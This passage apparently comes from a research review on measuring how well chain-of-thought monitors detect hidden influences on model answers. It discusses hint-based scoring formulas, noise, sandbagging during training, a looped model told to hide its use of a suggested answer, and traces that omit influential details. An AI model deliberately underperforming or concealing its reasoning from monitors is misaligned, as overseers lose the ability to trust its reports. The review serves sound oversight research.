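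These ranges reflect what this kind of experiment can't observe, so more runs can't narrow them. The ranges are narrower when the hinted answer is one the model would almost never give without the hint. An overseer wants to know how much the traces are sure to disclose, so the lower bound is the safer figure to report.

The choice of bound can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained three models by three methods to describe how hints influenced them, and scored each with three monitors. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations, and the lower-bound score in 26. The largest gain was from 46 to 76 by the upper bound and from 37 to 62 by the lower. But on one task with logic puzzles, training raised a model's upper-bound score by 12 points and reduced its lower-bound score by 6.

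Noise can also distort the score. Researchers exclude questions on which the hint seems to have no effect, but a hint that truly has no effect will appear to have a positive one almost half the time. On such a question, R is positive by chance, and the score is zero even though the monitor correctly reports no influence.

Guan and colleagues found that this had produced a false alarm about one of OpenAI's own models. Monitorability seemed to fall during a long training run on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the score increasingly reflected noise. OpenAI now uses 60% of the 30 runs per condition to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this filter, too few questions qualified after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score.

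Fu and colleagues used eight runs per condition and kept questions where the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without it. A question where the hint has no effect and the answer's rate stays at 50% will still pass that test about 40% of the time, so noise may well affect their results for individual tasks.

### Several scores under similar names

Published scores also differ in how they treat false alarms. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the full version of OpenAI's formula for planted hints:

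sensitivity × √(specificity without the hint × specificity with the hint).

Fu and colleagues leave out the specificity measured without the hint, because it varied little between their models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses sensitivity alone. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 99% without the hint and a specificity of 80% with it would score 71% by the formula that uses all three rates, 64% by Fu and colleagues' formula and 80% by sensitivity alone.

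A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity, and so does a model that attributes every answer to every hint. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also measures monitorability by the sensitivity, or recall, of a monitor that sees the inputs and the trace, and reports a decrease relative to earlier models. A fall in recall is still informative if the false alarm rate stays the same, so readers need both figures.

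Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass each word through the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing it down. They told a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, to hide its use of a suggested answer. When they doubled the number of loops from four to eight, its score on logic puzzles fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on most other tasks changed little, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Each question was run only four times, so the estimate for any one question is very rough.

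### Omissions in traces that the model needed

METR's results suggested that reasoning tends to appear in the trace when the model needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B hard classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. To measure a detail's influence, they compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without that detail in the record. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without one.

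The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed a trace, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the traces, and the monitorability scores for both were close to zero. Bürger and colleagues drew two separate batches of 1,000 traces for each condition, because using the same traces to select cases and to score them would bias the results.

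The model could not have settled on these diagnoses before writing, so the traces weren't rationalizations of answers it already had. To test whether the model ignored the patient's sex while reasoning and used it only at the last moment, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the detail and inserted it just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through writing the trace, probably as a slight bias spread over many steps.

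Bürger and colleagues conclude that a trace can be necessary for the answer without stating every fact that shaped it. They expect facts to become visible in the trace when the model must spend many consecutive steps on them. This would fit METR's results, since its complex clues took a lot of work to decipher.

Bürger and colleagues' score credits a trace only if a judge finds that it actively uses the detail in its reasoning, which is a stricter test than asking what a reader could learn. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that the traces leak nothing, because a monitor with many examples might still detect an influence that subtly changes the wording. The influence could also travel through the model's internal states without affecting the words. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments covered harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

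*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models to write informative traces raised a measure of the trace's causal influence on the output about sixfold on the MBPP coding task. The monitor's recall on that task rose from 0% to 49.3%. The causal measure didn't improve on safety benchmarks.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a language model to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, without planting anything. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers scored only traces with correct answers to hard questions, where the model being tested probably needed its trace.

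Emmons and colleagues checked the scores by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. Five models from 2025 then scored between 97% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage. They recommend the method as an easy way for developers to notice when a change in training makes traces less readable, and as a complement to tests with models that try to evade monitors.

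In this framework, legibility measures how much of the trace a human reader can use, and coverage measures whether the trace accounts for the output. Neither measures whether the trace shows why the model gave that output, so a trace that gives a complete derivation but omits the leaked key should get full marks for both. The implied gain function rewards a reader for being able to reconstruct the answer but not for learning what caused it.
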